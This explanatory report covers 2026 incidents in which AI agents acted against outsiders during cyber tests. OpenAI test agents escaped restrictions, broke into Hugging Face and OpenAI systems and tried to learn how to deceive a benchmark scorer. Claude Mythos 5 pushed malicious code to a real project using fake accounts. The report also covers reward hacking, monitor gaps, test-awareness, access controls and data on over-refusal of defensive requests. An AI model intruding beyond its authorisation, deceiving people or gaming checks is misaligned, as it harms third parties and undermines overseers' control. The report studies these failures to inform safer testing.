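Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from the night of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside its systems. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but enough succeeded for the agents to get further into the systems.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
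|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training, against OpenAI's restrictions | A team at OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Moved through OpenAI's network | An alert reached on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 9 to 10 July | Broke into an application at the cloud company Modal and found Hugging Face login details | OpenAI was unaware |
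| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 13 to 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access at OpenAI on the 19th | OpenAI began stopping the tests, traced the attack to its agents and admitted responsibility |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day. This change suggests that its response was slower than it wanted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was, and it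 reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that they ran on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack.

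OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had exposed its data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to its agents' activity inside its own network. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login details it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

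### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys that Hugging Face's services use, including login details for the company's messaging system.

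Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets and applications, and the software it distributes was clean. This mattered most to outsiders because developers run models from Hugging Face on their own machines. A tampered file could have spread the attack to many other organisations, much as Ukrainian accounting software spread NotPetya.

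According to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data stored at Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The agents do not seem to have tried to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its own keys, and it advised users to replace theirs.

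The application at Modal belonged to one of that company's customers and was running a related hacking benchmark. The agents found nothing useful in it but kept their access and used it for later attacks. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first statement that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services, using login details already exposed on the internet. They used two of the accounts to support the attack on Hugging Face and only read data in the other two.

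At OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. That statement does not cover Hugging Face's customers, and the agents had accessed five of their datasets.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and using the internet, both without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced the activity to agents moving through the company's network but decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it found and let testing resume.

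According to OpenAI, the people in charge on 5 July did not know how significant the May observations were. They repaired the service as if its weaknesses were the whole problem. That would have been enough for an ordinary fault, but the agents kept looking for new weaknesses and were back on the internet by 8 July. Anyone who had seen all three warnings would have had good reason to question the agents' behaviour as well as the security of the service.

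OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have caught the attack. They check the reasoning its models write out as they work for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered much of the company's training and most of its internal coding, but not the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

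On 27 June, nobody stopped the test in response to the alert. OpenAI has since told staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would have stopped the June test only if the system had classed that alert among the most severe.

By late August, OpenAI had also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

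### Why the agents attacked without orders

OpenAI's explanation starts with how it trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for scoring well, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including cheating. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. In one early example, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

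OpenAI found a more serious case in its own training. It had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent used a vulnerability to get the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the environment became more common, and training sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI says only that this may have made the later behaviour more likely. A comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI has not published one.

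The test gave agents more reason to cheat. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had also let some agents do far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they used more of it.

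OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack would score badly however skilled it was. It had also left out other protections, such as the standard instructions given to its public models. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software was less than a hundredth as likely to attack the systems around it. This is better evidence than the training data, because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the difference. The result also weakens the case for running the test as OpenAI did. Refusals have to be switched off to measure what a model can do, but monitoring the model need not change its score.

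Some of the agents suspected that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another stopped because of similar doubts, then went ahead when a third agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents behaved differently even though all were working for the same company on the same kind of task, so one agent behaving well in a test is weak evidence of how hundreds will behave.

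### What the agents were looking for

The explanation of why the agents chose Hugging Face has changed. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to try to get the solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, from Hugging Face's database.

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published an independent analysis that OpenAI had requested. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained without the intended flaw, as ExploitGym's published version does. According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it.

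The attack could not have improved the test agents' scores. OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check how a model reached its answer.

OpenAI's August account includes both explanations. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many agents continued the attack days after they had the answers. In November, Xinhua still reported only the earlier explanation, which it attributed to Hugging Face.

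METR and Redwood had good evidence for the later account. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, whereas OpenAI issued its first statement one day after linking the attack to its agents. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts and limited the analysis to 7 to 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack, joining at different times, so they may not all have had the same aim.

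The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only looking for answers, storing the answers more securely would remove much of the incentive to cheat. But a stricter scorer could make the problem worse if they were trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because it would give them another check to deceive. OpenAI plans to use more graders that assess how a model completed a task. To avoid the same problem, it also wants to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

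As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agents broke an explicit rule or nobody had thought to write one.

### California's lawsuit

In the week of OpenAI's August report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. A coalition of attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition demanded that the company keep its records and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe.

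On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a weak environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea that "rogue" AI was to blame.

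The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI's testing was unsafe and that the company misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. The second is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The state argues that anyone who depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk from the next loss of control.

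The complaint says that OpenAI recently told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to the complaint, the agents accessed or attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information.

California has not said how many of the 80 known incidents of agents getting out of control did any damage. An agent that only opens a forbidden website is also out of control, but some news coverage could leave the impression that all 80 incidents were like the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), for example, quotes Bonta as calling that attack "only one of 80 known incidents". On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious or on the same scale, though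 its review was still under way. OpenAI could settle the question by describing every incident, but the complaint accuses it of refusing to do so and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. But OpenAI's first statement said that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to Willison, both versions are partly right, because OpenAI noticed that agents were attacking its own network but needed Hugging Face's reply to connect them to the attack there.

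*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two later disclosures that Bonta uses against the company. In October, OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support Bonta's request for a court order, which depends on whether the danger continues, but they do not show what OpenAI knew in July.

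Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations, and it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, notes that the penalties would apply only to a defendant found responsible at trial.

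The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together pay $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading promise, the total could be very large. An order controlling how OpenAI may test its models would probably affect the company more than a $400,000 penalty.

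OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. Their disclosures make it fair to ask why California has sued only OpenAI, but they do not refute the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents.

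The case is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated the accusations in a newsletter the day before. No later filing or ruling appears to have been reported by early December, so the state's claims remain allegations.

### Who answers for an attack nobody ordered

Software cannot pay damages or go to prison, so responsibility for the attack has to fall on people or companies. Criminal law fits the case poorly because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed mostly at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris under it because he had deliberately sent his worm into other people's computers, though he had not meant it to do any damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, thought they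 had confined the agents. Some of them knew by June that agents were breaking rules, but there is no public evidence that anyone knew they would attack another company.

A civil claim for negligence would not require intent. The court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care and, if not, whether that failure had caused the harm. Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has been friendly towards OpenAI in public. In OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI has also given Hugging Face verified access to its models for defensive work. The customers whose datasets the agents accessed might sue instead, but they would probably have to show that they had suffered a loss.

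A court dividing the cost might also assign some of it to Hugging Face, because the agents exploited flaws in its software and used login details that had been left exposed on the internet. But Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and only OpenAI received the warnings in May and June.

California's approach avoids some of these difficulties because its case is about how OpenAI ran its business. The state does not need a victim who is willing to sue, or proof that anybody ordered the attack. The claim that OpenAI misled people looks like the stronger of the two. The company has admitted that its monitors did not cover these tests, so the state can compare that admission with the company's earlier promises. The result will depend on the exact wording of those promises. For instance, a promise to monitor "our models" is broader than a promise to monitor the models on sale.

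The nuisance claim is harder to establish. The state has to show that the harm amounted to a danger to the whole community, but the known harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, OpenAI and a few customers of other companies. The more than 80 losses of control may help the state's case if enough of them affected outsiders.

The case may depend largely on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The agents' use of zero-days counts in its favour, but OpenAI didn't need to predict the particular flaws to foresee an attack. It was testing how well its models could attack software, with safeguards reduced, and agents had already escaped their restrictions in May. OpenAI could reasonably have expected another escape, even if it could not have guessed that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

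The lawsuit could also lead other AI companies to disclose less, since much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own reports. A heading in its technical report even states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. California would presumably reply that OpenAI had already published too little, since it disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents. A legal duty to report every loss of control would reduce the incentive to disclose less, because companies could no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

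Whatever the court decides about the July incident, the next developer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and argued that every major lab has identified the same problem. That argument will count against any lab that runs a similar test without monitoring it.

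## The UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, agents in a British government test also began acting against outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven AI models could attack simulated networks. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

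### The task and the conditions

Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in one of two simulated networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, using Mythos 5 in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. OpenAI's agents had got round restrictions to reach the internet, but these agents did not need to. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. Until then, it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

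In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach its users. The project had nothing to do with the test. The agent found it by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that matched the exercise's theme, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a change containing malicious code and used several fake identities to argue for it. It also sent messages to real people and tried to mislead their AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

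One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved may therefore not be independent, and nine in 43 is only a rough guide to how often the model would do this unprompted.

### Discovery and clean-up

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious change and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the test itself while it ran, and the alert depended on the agent's decision to use Tor.

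People outside AISI stopped the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent then used a separate fake account to try to discredit Demir, but the maintainer rejected the change.

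AISI told GitHub what had happened, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the users the agent had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. The finding leaves out smaller harms to the maintainer, who had to deal with a deceptive campaign, and to Demir, who faced a public attempt to discredit him for giving an accurate warning.

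A fault in the test may have encouraged the attacks. In some runs, the task description wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models as it had configured them. According to iTnews, however, the vetted organisations with access to Mythos 5 also receive it without the classifiers built into Fable 5, the version for general use, so AISI's setup was closer to normal use of Mythos 5 than its statement suggests.

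### Replaying the attack

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had known it was dealing with real people. The agent had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation without internet access. They published the results on 23 October.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it occasionally replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5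 resumed work from the edited summary as if it had learned all this earlier, while another model simulated the results of everything it tried to do.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. A run counted as an attack if the model took, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. At the same point in the task, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

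With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked just as often, including in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Ignorance therefore can't explain its behaviour in the replay, since it could give the right answer from the same information.

An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. AISI's failure to set such limits in July therefore probably mattered. Still, 12 percent is a high rate of disobedience to a direct order, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent. An instruction from the user or developer might have worked better than one in the summary.

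Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Mythos 5.1, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

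### Why the answers and the conduct differed

A model considers the maintainer when asked a direct question, but may never do so while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

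When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it often reasoned badly. It took the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use one. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That conclusion follows only if the attack itself was part of the exercise.

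The researchers listed 15 such errors, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. Another model judged that in 18 of the 25 runs the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and that in one run it pointed towards a link.

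Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model seemed to reach whatever conclusion let it continue. They think training may have rewarded such reasoning when it helped a model finish a task, but they say their evidence for this is indirect.

If an agent writes that its target is simulated, a monitor that reads its reasoning may also mistake an attack on a real person for part of an exercise. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason.

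### Anthropic's assessment

When AISI first disclosed the incident, Anthropic emphasised the testing, calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October the company was examining its model's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

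Anthropic had already studied four incidents in other tests, where it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic explains that a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Claude therefore had some reason to think its targets were simulated, but Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief. The model had less reason to believe this in AISI's test, where internet access was intentional.

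Anthropic was judging its own product, but its conclusion is unflattering and AISI's experiments support it. The two organisations shared their findings as they went, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. AISI has given the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

### Why newer models are hard to judge

AISI also tested whether models would attack outsiders in other situations. It automatically generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

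| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
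| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes some of the low rates less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be an underestimate, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to almost zero for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but the newer models also say much more often that they may be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2 percent of runs. A model that refrains only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that never attacks strangers, but it could be dangerous in ordinary use.

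XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. For AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues say only that their results cannot rule out that the newer models behave well because they suspect they are being tested. A model's remarks about being tested would not settle the question, because a model that suspects a test might have behaved well anyway.

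Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack expecting no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and models can be wrong about what is simulated. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic, and in July, Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by saying they were simulated.

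### What testers owe to outsiders

A company that hires a red team can accept the risk to its own systems but not to anyone else's. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed AISI to switch off their filters, but nobody had asked the project's maintainer for permission. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

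AISI could have avoided much of the risk and still run a useful test. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI could have supplied those tools inside a closed network or allowed connections only to the sites that host them. It already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Such limits make a test less realistic, because a real attacker can search for information and contact people. But testers can still study deception by setting up their own software project and recruiting people who agree to act as its maintainers.

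A full simulation protects outsiders best. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI learned this before the model's public release, without exposing anyone to the attacks. However, models may recognise the simulation, which matters more when testers are studying what a model will choose to do than what it can do. There may not yet be a way to study a model's choices that is safe for outsiders and that the model will not recognise as a test.

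After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and that most testing could resume. Testers must now justify internet access each time. AISI (2026) also wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Under that rule, a model's good record in earlier tests would not be enough to justify giving it access to strangers.

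## Controls on AI systems that can write exploits

When AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the developers let it switch off the conversation filters that ordinary customers face. Companies also control models that can write exploits by deciding who may use them, training them to refuse some requests and banning accounts that break the rules. Attackers and researchers have at times got past these safeguards, which is one reason companies use several together.

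### Who may use the model

Red teams need much the same help from a model as criminals do. A company can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking, so Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified access schemes. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and each company relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access until October 2026, now has three tiers, all of which include the company's Mythos models. Individuals, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. They need a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

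Anthropic requires Red Team Access for developing exploits and grants it only to organisations. A security firm must supply evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Firms without either can show, among other things, that they are at least a year old and employ two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is causing delays. It reviews applications for the top tier, Specialized Access, with the US government.

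OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised security model. OpenAI has since divided the scheme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and made it part of a set of security products named Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
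| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Exploit development and authorised break-ins |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks and research, on more models; specialised security models |

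Both companies keep some limits. Anthropic bars all users from extorting people, interfering in elections, causing physical damage, destroying data on a mass scale and launching denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it fails. OpenAI forbids use against systems that the customer neither owns nor has permission to test. A security firm needs Anthropic's separate approval to use the relaxed model for its clients, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's customers may use Daybreak access only internally, and a separate partner programme covers services to others.

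A criminal who stole a verified account would get its relaxed safeguards. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will therefore require even Defense Access users to have phishing-resistant logins, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an approved user switches them on.

Anthropic gives individuals its strongest security models but limits what they can do with them, while OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for organisations in the Red tier. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in every attempt. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber risk and said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

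Anthropic's approach depends on separating work that confirms a vulnerability from work that exploits it. This is difficult because defenders often confirm a vulnerability by writing a proof of concept, which is already a large step towards an exploit. Someone who misuses Defense Access may therefore get much of what an attacker needs.

### What models refuse and filters block

Developers train models to decline clearly malicious requests. A trained refusal works wherever the model runs, but it relies on the model to judge a conversation in which the user may be lying. The model also has to recognise harm while working on a task, which Mythos 5 did badly in AISI's test.

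Filters are separate programs that look for dangerous content in a conversation and can stop it without depending on the main model's judgement. AppSec Santa (2026) describes the filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, which scan each request before the model can respond. Anthropic hoped to learn enough from them to release models as capable as Mythos Preview more widely, and it did so with Fable 5 less than two months later.

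The filters originally distinguished two kinds of request, according to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's scheme. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic blocked them for everyone. It also blocked high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but verified users could have that block lifted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows similar exemptions in the life sciences, but approval for security work does not relax the safeguards on biology.

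The three tiers divide the dual-use category more finely, which should let Anthropic help a company analyse malware without letting every employee there build exploits. But finer rules are harder for a filter to apply, and Anthropic warns approved users that it may still block some work their tier allows.

### What leads to a ban

Staff who investigate an account can examine weeks of activity, while a filter judges a request in seconds. The account's history may show a series of victims even when a single request to scan a network looks innocent. Anthropic's investigators uncovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign this way.

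To make such investigations possible, Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it keep records of their conversations. Its staff review automated warnings, and the company can restrict or withdraw access if it finds a violation. Keeping these records is a problem for customers with secret code or confidential clients. Anthropic exempts some of them and is developing a version that would keep the records in storage the customer controls.

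A ban cannot undo the help the model has already given, and any attack tools the model has written still work. But a ban interrupts operations that need the model continuously, and the investigation behind it gives the company a reason to warn the victims.

### How often the controls are wrong

A safeguard can fail by allowing a harmful request or by blocking a legitimate one. Stricter filters usually reduce the first error and increase the second. Because most security requests are legitimate, even an accurate filter can block far more defenders than attackers. For example, if a filter received a million legitimate requests and a thousand malicious ones, and classified 99 percent of each group correctly, it would block 10,000 legitimate requests and 990 malicious ones, and let ten malicious ones through.

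Public measurements of these controls are patchy. The most encouraging result on preventing harmful help is still from ExploitGym, where OpenAI's standard filters blocked every undisguised request. Those filters would presumably also have wrongly blocked a red team with permission to test its own network.

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) was an early attempt to measure both errors. It tested models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and found that many models could reject most of the harmful requests while answering most of the harmless ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a larger problem in 2,390 requests from a student network-defence competition. Models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help securing systems and 34.3 percent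 of those about analysing malware.

In the same study, models refused more often when the students stated that they had permission. This frustrates honest users, but anyone can type such a statement, so it is weak evidence of permission. Verified access replaces the user's claim with something the company has checked.

Working defenders describe similar problems. AppSec Santa's writer was studying a worm that targeted Claude Code, and Claude Code refused to discuss it. Hugging Face's investigators had to switch to a downloadable model while OpenAI's agents were still uncontained. These cases show that over-refusal can matter in an emergency, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because people rarely write about the requests that went through. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate in the terms of its scheme.

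### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these controls require the company to run the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't need an account, so nobody checks their identity and the company has no account to ban. The company's filters run on its servers, so they don't check what a downloaded copy reads or writes. The trained refusals come with the model, but the user can remove them, and the company cannot recall the copy or find out who has it.

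AISI estimates that the best downloadable models are only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Attackers do not always need the best model, and many who used ARTEX chose cheap models from DeepSeek.

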